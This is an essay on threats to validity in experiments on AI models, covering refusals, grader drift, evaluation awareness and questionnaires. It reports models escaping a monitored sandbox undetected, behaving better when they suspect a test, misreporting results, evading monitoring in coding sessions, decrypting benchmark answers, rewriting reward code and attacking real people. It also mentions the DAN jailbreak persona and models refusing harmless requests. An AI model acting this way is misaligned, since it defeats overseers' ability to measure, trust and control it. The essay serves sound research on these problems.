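Using identical copies of an AI as subjects protects an experiment against some errors but not others. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, 1963) lists the main threats to internal validity, which are the ways something other than the treatment can produce the observed difference.

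| Threat | How it misleads in studies of people | Do copying and resetting remove it? | How it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Some outside event happens between two measurements | Yes, for a stored model | Live websites, real users, silent model changes |
| Maturation | Subjects grow older, tired or bored | Yes | Long conversations, in which answers become less stable |
| Testing | Taking one test changes the result of the next | Yes, if each test uses a fresh copy | Saved memories, or test questions in the training text |
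| Instrumentation | The raters or instruments change during the study | No | An AI grader that its maker updates |
| Regression to the mean | Subjects chosen for extreme scores come out closer to average next time | No | Prompts or runs chosen for extreme behaviour |
| Selection | The groups differed before the treatment | Yes, for copies of one model | Comparisons between models, or details the model fills in |
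| Dropout | Different kinds of people leave each group | No | Refusals and unusable answers |

An eighth entry covers combinations, such as two groups that mature at different speeds.

History returns as a confound when an experiment involves real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The rate of a typical kind varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Users' requests and OpenAI's hidden instructions both changed over time. Anyone comparing last month's model with this month's on live traffic could mistake such changes for an effect of the new weights.

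Selection effects can return through the prompt. Suppose one copy of a model reads that a loan applicant earns £30,000 and another reads that the applicant earns £90,000. The copies are identical, but the second may also assume that the applicant is older and better educated. Lin calls this background-reconstruction confounding. Stating the applicant's age and education in both prompts helps, but it also draws the model's attention to details it might otherwise have ignored.

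### Refusals as dropout

If a stressful treatment drives the most anxious volunteers out of a study, the people who stay will make it look harmless. A model cannot leave, but it can refuse the task, and researchers often calculate their results from the remaining runs. Suppose a researcher tests whether a warning stops a model from cheating, with 100 runs in each condition:

| | Refused | Cheated | Worked honestly | Cheating, without refusals | Cheating, all runs |
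|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 30 | 60 | 33% | 30% |
| Warning | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

Leaving out the refusals makes the warning look harmful, although the model cheated in fewer runs.

A similar calculation applies to a result published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the least protected environment succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of this model's runs. If refusals were equally common in that environment, the model escaped unnoticed in about 0.36 × 45% = 16% of all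 runs, and an earlier model that never refused could have come close to that rate.

AISI's percentage is better for judging the monitor, because the monitor has nothing to catch when the model refuses. The percentage of all runs is more useful for judging how often the model would escape.

With a model, researchers can also study the dropouts by going back to just before a refusal, resampling until the model goes ahead, and seeing what it does next. This shows only how the model behaves once it has agreed, so researchers still need to report refusals as a separate outcome. The same is true of incoherent answers, which Domingues and colleagues left out of their misalignment scores.

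### Graders that change or take sides

Few researchers can read thousands of transcripts, so they often have another language model score them. If the grader makes mistakes,

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless cases it flags

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and the grader flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 13.5%. If the grader's maker then updates it so that it flags 10% of harmless runs, the measured rate rises to 18% with no change in the model's behaviour. A researcher who scored the control runs before the update and the treated runs after it would find a false effect of 4.5 percentage points.

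Transcripts are files, so the researcher can rescore them all with one version of the grader. Williams and colleagues finalised the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour before a model's release and used the same procedure after it.

A grader that never changes can still favour one condition. If a treatment makes a model more polite and the grader mistakes politeness for honesty, the treated runs will look more honest no matter how many there are. Blind scoring presents the transcripts in random order and hides which condition each came from. This prevents bias from knowing the condition, but the grader still sees the politeness because it is part of the answer. To detect this bias, people need to score a sample from each condition and check whether the grader's errors differ between conditions.

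Human readers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a human review of runs in which a grader had marked Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

### Extreme results that fade

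Suppose a researcher runs each of 500 prompts ten times, and the model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each run. About six of the prompts will, by chance, produce misbehaviour in at least four of their ten runs. If the researcher adds a warning to these six and runs them again, the rate will fall from 40% or more to about 10%, just as it would have without the warning.

Copying makes this error easy to correct, though it does not prevent it. The researcher can rerun the six prompts unchanged alongside the versions with the warning, much as Canale and Soulis did with their placebo runs.

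Rerunning does not help if the prompts reflect one model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. A new model with different weaknesses will tend to look better on them than its predecessors, even if it misbehaves just as often elsewhere. Williams and colleagues used the set to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these predictions were right in 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for predictions based on an ordinary sample of conversations. Selection may be only part of the reason, since the prompts are also unlike most of what users ask.

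### Trying many prompts and reporting one

Small changes in wording or formatting can have large effects on models' answers. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In other studies, extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Being able to test many wordings quickly gives the experimenter a lot of freedom. Someone who tries 20 wordings of an experiment with no real effect has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. Running all 20 with 200 volunteers per wording would take months, but with a model it may take an afternoon.

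Rerunning an experiment with the same prompts would expose a result that came from lucky sampling, but a result that depends on one unusual wording would appear every time.

Lin's guide for psychologists recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before collecting data. The plan should include the prompts, how to treat refusals, and when to stop. Without a stopping rule, a researcher who can always add more runs may continue until the difference becomes significant. Preregistration is easier to evade with models than with people, since a researcher can run the whole experiment in an hour and then register the version that worked.

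Williams and colleagues had a better safeguard in their main study. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use and fixed the predictions before looking at the actual rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They found no support for one of their three preregistered hypotheses. Overall, their predictions were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

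Researchers can also write many versions of a prompt, test a random selection, and report both the average effect and how much it varies between versions. If they need to adjust a prompt first, they can do so on one set of questions and measure the result on another, as Lin advises for models that classify text.

### Subjects who guess the purpose

All these remedies leave one confound in place. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne described asking some acquaintances for a favour and other people to take part in a brief experiment. He then asked both groups to do five push-ups. The first group typically asked "Why?" and the second asked "Where?"

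Orne then looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would give up. Each volunteer got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and was told to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, volunteers had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still continued for hours. Many assumed that the task had some purpose, such as testing endurance.

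Orne concluded that people in experiments try to be good subjects by working out what the researcher hopes to find and helping to confirm it. The cues that reveal this, including rumours about the study, the instructions and the procedure, are called *demand characteristics*. Random assignment does not remove them, because people who receive a treatment may guess its purpose.

The counterpart in a model is *evaluation awareness*, which means recognising that a situation is a test. Published rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, largely because researchers count different things. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2:

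| What they counted | Staged tests of deceptive behaviour | Real conversations | Replayed real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, classified the run as a test | 99.99% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| The model's reasoning discussed grading or oversight | 61.87% | 0.12% | 0.076% |
| The model's reasoning said that this was a test of its behaviour | 26.80% | 0.018% | 0.007% |

The first measure shows how easy the tests are to recognise, which is different from how often the model thinks about being tested. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

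One of the highest recent figures comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. In some of those runs, the model may have reached no conclusion or decided that the situation was real, and the figure does not measure how often the thought changed its behaviour.

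Anthropic's audit of the same model used a stricter measure. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an AI judge scored each transcript after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape an important choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse.

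Models can develop evaluation awareness without any training on tests of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed o3 through a stage of training aimed only at ability, during which the share of runs where it said its behaviour was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

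### Why more runs do not help

Suspicion comes from the weights and from cues in the prompt, and every copy has the same ones. If s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, then

measured rate = s × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but in only 1% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 3.8% of test runs and 19.8% of real conversations. A million test runs would make the 3.8% estimate very precise but would not bring it closer to 19.8%.

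Psychologists can ask volunteers after a study whether they guessed its purpose, and compare those who did with those who did not. Researchers can sort a model's runs in the same way, but this reintroduces selection bias, because something earlier in the model's reasoning may have led it both to suspect the purpose and to behave as it did.

Comparing two conditions cancels out the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the suspicion is equally common in both and has the same effect. A treatment can easily change that suspicion. In one version of a test in OpenAI's metagaming study, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its release, while in another version a low score would block it. Reasoning about evaluation became significantly more common during training in the first version but not in the second.

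### Adding a line about testing

An experimenter can measure the effect of suspicion by forking the context and telling one copy that it is in a test. peralice did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding a line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

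A model's behavior may depend less on whether it thinks it is being tested than on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. The finding also fits Orne's account, in which subjects respond to what they believe the experimenter wants.

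Tests can make a model look worse or better than it is. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. In a test of ability, recognising the test can inflate the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

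A model can also be wrong to suspect that a situation is simulated. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that nobody was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

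Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to remove the cues that a conversation is a test. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. This fork changes the weights but keeps the context the same. The table of their measurements shows that GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

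The replays gave useful but imperfect forecasts. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. When Williams and colleagues excluded those errors, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

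Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. In one study, a language model imitated the tools' responses, using varying amounts of information. Another model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

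Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

Replays cover only situations that users have already created. Researchers will still have to stage rare ones, such as an executive with a secret affair scheduling an AI's deletion. They may also learn less from staged tests as models improve. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

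A model may still recognise tests after it stops mentioning them. In a test about falsifying records, a version of o3 from late in its ability training discussed oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released version discussed oversight in 2.7% and misbehaved in 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for its own sake or had only learned not to write about oversight. Access to a model's internals can help answer this question. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which weakening one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects.

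Researchers can avoid staging by studying what agents do at work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Nobody assigned these sessions to conditions, so the users, tasks and models all differed at once. The study can show how common the behaviour was, but finding its cause would require rerunning a session with one thing changed.

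## Subjects that have read the psychology literature

A language model's training text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of illness. When a model behaves as a psychological theory predicts, it may be reproducing what it learned about how people behave, without any process like the one the theory describes. This explanation doesn't apply to a rat that gives up trying to escape electric shocks, because the rat has no knowledge of the research on learned helplessness.

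The model may have read the questions of a published test and descriptions of how people answer them. Researchers call this contamination and can avoid it by writing new questions. But a model can also extrapolate from general descriptions of human behaviour to an unfamiliar test, just as someone who has read enough about anxiety can fill in a new anxiety questionnaire the way an anxious person would. Unlike test awareness, extrapolation does not require the model to suspect a test.

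### An ambush, a relaxation exercise and a questionnaire

In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory's 20 questions about how anxious a person feels at the moment. Given the questions alone, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. It scored in the high-anxiety range when the questions followed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush. According to the University of Zurich's *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, the stories more than doubled the score, and those about combat and military life had the strongest effect. Adding a relaxation text after the story lowered the score, though not to its original level. The researchers used a vacuum-cleaner manual as a neutral comparison text.

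*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) reported that texts meant to induce anxiety made some models' answers more biased, by an unknown mechanism.

The comparison with the manual shows that the content of the stories mattered, but not why. Schulz and Scheuber point out that published writing makes it easy to predict how a trauma story followed by anxiety questions will continue. Lin calls this *mechanistic substitution*, meaning that something other than the process a test is meant to measure produces the expected answer. A model might agree with "I feel anxious in social situations" just because such words often occur together.

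Because the relaxation text changed only GPT-4's context, it did not treat anything lasting in the model, and its effect disappears in a new conversation.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models could recall four popular questionnaires. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item's text, and scored how close the answer was in meaning to the real item, with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait the item measures. Most models therefore seemed to recall little more than the general subject. GPT-5 scored 0.56, and it correctly filled in an item's missing keyword 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%.

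Models were much better at recognising what an item measures. When matching items to traits, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 out of 1. Guessing among five traits would give 0.2. The strongest models could also choose answers to produce a requested score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

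Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but only the recall tests are good evidence that a model has seen the items. Someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can still tell that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about extraversion.

A model can appear to have a consistent personality when it is obvious what a questionnaire's items measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote items to make their purpose less obvious, and models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. Some of the original consistency must therefore have come from models recognising which items belonged together.

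A model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have seen the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire from 1991. But its training text will include many descriptions of nervous people, so it could still extrapolate from them to answer the questionnaire as a nervous person would.

### Asking other models to predict the result

Schulz and Scheuber propose testing for extrapolation by asking readers who know the literature to predict the result before the experiment. If the readers predict it correctly, the experiment cannot distinguish a model with an anxiety-like state from one that continues the text as the literature would suggest. Human experts could make the predictions, but language models are cheaper.

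1. Decide how close a forecast must be to count as a match, taking into account how much the results vary between runs.
2. Choose at least two forecasting models from developers other than the maker of the model under study. Ask each whether it already knows the experiment.
3. Show them the text and describe the measurement. Ask what a healthy adult would score after reading the text, then what a model would score, using several wordings of each question.
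4. Run the experiment repeatedly and report every forecast beside the result.

A copy of the model under study would make a poor forecaster. Its forecast might match the result simply because the same weights were given the same question twice, or miss because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the method on the anxiety study with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All four answered that they did not know the study. GPT-4o has the same developer as GPT-4, so its forecasts did not count. Based on what a person would score, the other three correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise in scores after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts. They did not predict the score for each combination of texts.

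The study came out in March 2025, and a model may have learned from an article that it cannot identify when asked. The forecasts are supposed to come from the literature about people, so forecasts from a model trained before the study appeared would be better evidence.

Bayes' rule shows what a correct forecast changes:

odds of an anxiety-like state after the result = odds before × P(result if there is a state) / P(result from extrapolation alone)

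Suppose an anxiety-like state would produce the rise with probability 0.9. Someone who thinks extrapolation would produce it with probability 0.1 will multiply the odds of a state by nine after seeing the rise. If the forecasts show that extrapolation would also produce it with probability 0.9, the odds should stay the same. A correct forecast is not evidence against a state, because a model with such a state would make the same forecast.

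The questionnaire score was the main evidence of anxiety in GPT-4. Psychologists can also predict how people will answer after reading about an ambush, but nobody concludes that those people are imitating textbooks, because there is other evidence of their anxiety, including physical reactions.

No forecast predicted that the score would also fall after the vacuum-cleaner manual, as it did in the published study. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on the four newer models, the rise and the fall after the relaxation texts appeared in all of them, but the fall after the manual did not. The fall after the manual may have been due to chance or to something peculiar to GPT-4.

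The other wrong forecast was for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In repeated runs, its score fell more after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted. This does not show that the model had been anxious, because forecasters can be wrong for other reasons, such as the wording of the question or their later training. Schulz and Scheuber suggest examining the model's internal activity to find out what caused the larger fall.

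They have tried the method on only one published result, and nobody has measured how often it is wrong. It will sometimes discard good evidence, because a real human-like process would often produce the results that the literature predicts.

### Letting an untrained copy read the training material

A forecaster can read a trauma story but not a change in another model's weights, so when further training has produced the behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*. This is the model from before that training, with the training examples or a written account of the training in its context during the test.

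If a copy that has only read the description behaves like the trained copy, reading was enough to produce the effect. If it behaves differently, the training did something that the description could not. Before drawing the second conclusion, the researcher has to show that the copy can use such a description in some other task, because a small model may fail to use any description at all. Even then, the evidence is weaker than a missed forecast, since the same material can have different effects when it is placed in the context and when it is trained into the weights.

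Being told about something can affect people differently from experiencing it. Olsson and Phelps (2004) gave some volunteers a shock after showing them a face, let others watch someone else receive the shock, and only told a third group that a shock would follow. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups showed the same fear response, measured by how well their skin conducted electricity. When the face appeared too briefly to see consciously, only the group that had been told about the shock showed no response. A told copy might likewise match a trained copy on an obvious measure and differ on a less obvious one, so it makes sense to test them on both.

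None of the studies in Schulz and Scheuber's review used a told copy, including Schulz's own experiment on copies with and without control over their rewards. That experiment used a very small model, so a told copy might have failed simply because it could not follow a written history of answers and rewards.

Told copies also miss some of the ways training text can influence behaviour. For example, rewards may strengthen a character the model learned about from its training text. In one experiment, a reasoning model rewarded for bad advice mentioned DAN more often in its chain of thought. DAN is a character internet users invented to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. To test whether such a character explains the behaviour, a researcher can tell an untrained copy to play it, without showing it any of the training material.

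### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber already knew 15 of the 43 studies in their audit, found 27 more through searches and added Schulz's own experiment.

Most of the studies used an untreated copy of the AI as a control. In 11 of them, this comparison also showed what kind of ability or tendency had changed and whether the change lasted. Another 25 studies had weaker evidence, often only a questionnaire score.

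None of the studies of text-trained models had ruled out extrapolation, partly because Schulz and Scheuber had only just proposed these tests in this form. The finding therefore shows what evidence is missing, and it does not mean that 43 sets of authors overlooked a standard precaution. They classed the studies as follows:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Induced a state but had not tested whether extrapolation explains it | 27 |
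| Induced a state that extrapolation from the input cannot explain | 9 |
| Measured a machine without inducing a state | 7 |

Six of the nine studies in the middle row used agents that had learned by trial and error and never read anything. In one of them, an agent that relied too heavily on its earliest experiences later learned its task worse than an identical agent that trained normally. In the remaining three studies, the researchers changed a model's internal activity while keeping its input the same, so differences in the text could not explain the results.

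Thirteen studies contained evidence for another explanation of their own results. In 12 of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the text reproduced at least part of the effect. One study tested whether chatbots could develop a gambling addiction by letting them choose their bets on a losing slot machine. Half of the prompts mentioned that the machine might have hidden patterns. The reasoning that the researchers interpreted as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

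Only two studies induced a state in language models purely through the consequences of the models' answers, without describing the state. One was Schulz's. In the other, models were trained on tasks that let them earn rewards without doing the work. These models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, though only rarely.

Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One compared two explanations of the disorganised speech of psychosis, but its results matched neither explanation alone. Another compared explanations of depression by counting symptoms afterwards, without first working out what each explanation predicted. Schulz's study compared two accounts of learned helplessness, but it did not include a copy of the subject that was only told about the training, so it could not rule out that a description would have had the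 same effect.

Language models also did the audit's coding. Claude Opus 5.5 rated every study using Schulz and Scheuber's rules, and GPT-6 Astra rated them again without seeing the first ratings. They agreed on the class of 41 of the 43 studies, but less on whether a study had excluded other explanations. No human coder has checked the ratings. It is fairly easy to tell whether a study used a told copy, so that part of the audit is probably reliable. The count of 13 studies with evidence against themselves depends more on judgement.

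### Does the questionnaire measure anything in a model?

Even if a questionnaire is new to a model, the scores may not mean what they mean in people. Lin draws on a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures a property only if the subject has that property and changes in it affect the score. A questionnaire validated on people therefore has to be validated again for models.

Researchers can first check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". When they prompted models to play different personalities, the answers did not separate clearly into the five traits found in people.

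Answers may also reflect the format of the questions. As noted earlier, GPT-3.5 switched from conservative to liberal when researchers reversed the order of the options. Some models tend to agree with any statement, and many favour the socially desirable answer. If a model gives the desirable answer to every item, a scale can look highly consistent even though it does not distinguish one trait from another.

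*MindShift* (2025) defends the use of human questionnaires on language models. It tested models with the MMPI, a long-established clinical personality test. The researchers added a bias towards or against a trait to the prompt and checked whether the score moved in the expected direction. In large models, the score moved as expected 95% to 100% of the time for strong biases. They concluded that the test is valid for language models.

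This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that knows what the items measure can change its answers to fit the prompt, as GPT-5 did when Han and colleagues asked it for a particular score. *MindShift* also used the MMPI's built-in check for inconsistent answers, which identified unreliable results from some models. But a model that consistently plays a character would pass that check.

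The strongest test is whether the answers predict behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of the replies for the same traits.

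The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although people agreed more reliably about this trait than about any other. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but the models' self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote. With only 25 models, the true correlation for any one trait could still be moderate. Outdated items or traits meant for humans cannot explain the poor overall result, because the items were new and written for chatbots.

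Language models also rated the replies. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with these ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to have people check AI raters, including the AI raters in Schulz and Scheuber's audit.

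There is better evidence that models' answers predict their behaviour when the questions are about a specific action. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across a card game about risk, a test of honesty and a test of going along with others, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, about what psychologists find in people. Scores on the Big Five personality traits barely predicted behaviour.

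However, the models' answers were still in the context when the models began the task, so the link may come from the same kind of carry-over that affects a series of survey questions. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked the questions in a separate conversation, the link for going along with others collapsed. The link for implicit bias reversed, so that a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers. Such a questionnaire could help predict behaviour, but its answers cannot be taken at face value.

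| | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Contreras: new items and human ratings | 25 models | 0.09 |
| Song and colleagues: value questionnaires and likely replies | Ten values within each model | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Song and colleagues: personality questionnaires and likely replies | Five traits within each model | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues: Big Five scores and three tasks, same conversation | About 54 set-ups of each model | 0.06 to 0.07 at best |
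| Kocielnik and colleagues: specific questions and three tasks, same conversation | About 54 set-ups of each model | 0.40 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because a questionnaire could rank models correctly without showing which of a given model's traits is strongest. Song and colleagues measured the probabilities that eight open-weight models assigned to prepared replies to real requests. To check that the replies were a fair test, they also showed them to people, who tended to identify with the replies that matched their own questionnaire results. The replies and the questionnaires therefore measure related things in people.

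Song and colleagues found their most direct evidence of extrapolation by telling models to answer as people from particular demographic groups. The models' questionnaire answers then shifted much as real people's do, but the probabilities of their replies to everyday requests did not. The models seem to have learned how such people fill in questionnaires without behaving like them elsewhere.

### The comparison with laboratory animals

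Magdalena Wekenborg, Jakob Kather and colleagues in Dresden propose using language models as experimental systems for research on mental illness. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standard texts to induce seven states, including sadness, anxiety and stress, in six models. The models rated the strength of each state, and a mindfulness exercise lowered the ratings. After a text meant to induce sadness, the models also completed sentences more negatively, as people with depression tend to do.

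The sentence test does not rely on the model's description of itself, but extrapolation could also explain its results, since sad text usually continues with more sad words. Schulz and Scheuber add that the mindfulness text more than halved the ratings even in models that had not read an emotional text. This shows that ratings can fall when there is no induced state to relieve, but it does not refute the Dresden team's interpretation, because a calm person might also report less stress after a breathing exercise.

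Wekenborg and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it with research on animals. A rodent can help scientists study schizophrenia even if it never has delusions. In the Nautilus interview *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg gives the example of a mouse with a deleted gene that behaves as if it had a personality disorder. Researchers can study some aspects of the disorder in the mouse, and how treatments affect them, without claiming that the mouse has the disorder. *Could AI transform mental health research?* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports the team's further argument that animals cannot capture the complexity and subjectivity of human behaviour. Animals also cannot describe how they feel, and Wekenborg considers it an important advantage that researchers can ask a language model.

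The comparison is a good answer to the objection that models have no feelings. The team does not claim that they do, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* reports that the team describes the models' reactions as metaphorical. But a rodent is useful because scientists think it shares some process with patients, and a language model's giving similar answers is not enough to show that it does too. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from matching answers. A model's description of sadness is poor evidence of such a mechanism because the model can produce it from the many descriptions of sadness it has read.

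Wekenborg concedes that "we don't know" whether a model is simply recognising the design of the study and playing along, but replies that the output changes either way. For some purposes, the change in output is enough. If a stressed doctor's message makes a hospital's AI system give worse advice, patients may suffer whether or not anything in the system resembles stress.

Wekenborg also asks why a model trained on so much human knowledge should not be able to predict how someone with depression would respond to a treatment. This is a better argument for the research, but it treats the model as a forecaster instead of a laboratory animal, and a forecaster may be right without sharing any process with patients. Schulz and Scheuber accept using models as forecasters, provided that researchers check the predictions against trials in people.

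The Dresden team plans to first compare the models' responses to established therapies with people's. The models were probably trained on reports of how well those therapies work, so a match would be weak evidence that they can judge a new one. A fairer test would use trials whose results appeared after the models' training ended. Wekenborg can imagine regulators eventually requiring a new therapy to work on language models before anyone tries it on people. Without evidence from trials published after training, that rule could block a therapy that works for reasons the literature has not yet described.

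## How far control over behaviour makes up for not seeing the mechanism

Two machines can give the same answers while working differently inside. A researcher with *mechanistic access*, the ability to read and alter a model's weights and internal activity, can look for the difference directly. Most customers of commercial models lack this access, but they can run as many copies of a conversation as they can pay for. How much they can learn about the mechanism this way is partly a mathematical question.

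### Two copies of a sealed machine

Edward Moore studied the question for very simple machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Each machine is always in one of a limited number of states. In one common version, the experimenter presses a button, and the machine shows an output and moves to its next state. The output and the next state depend only on the button and the current state, which the experimenter can't see.

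Suppose the experimenter knows how a machine with three states works, but not which state it is in:

| Current state | Output after button a | Output after button b | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If button a gives 1, the machine was in state 1. If it gives 0, the machine was in state 2 or 3, and no later test can show which, because the machine is now in state 1 either way. Starting with button b similarly fails to distinguish states 1 and 2. If the three states are equally likely, an experiment on one machine identifies the starting state a third of the time.

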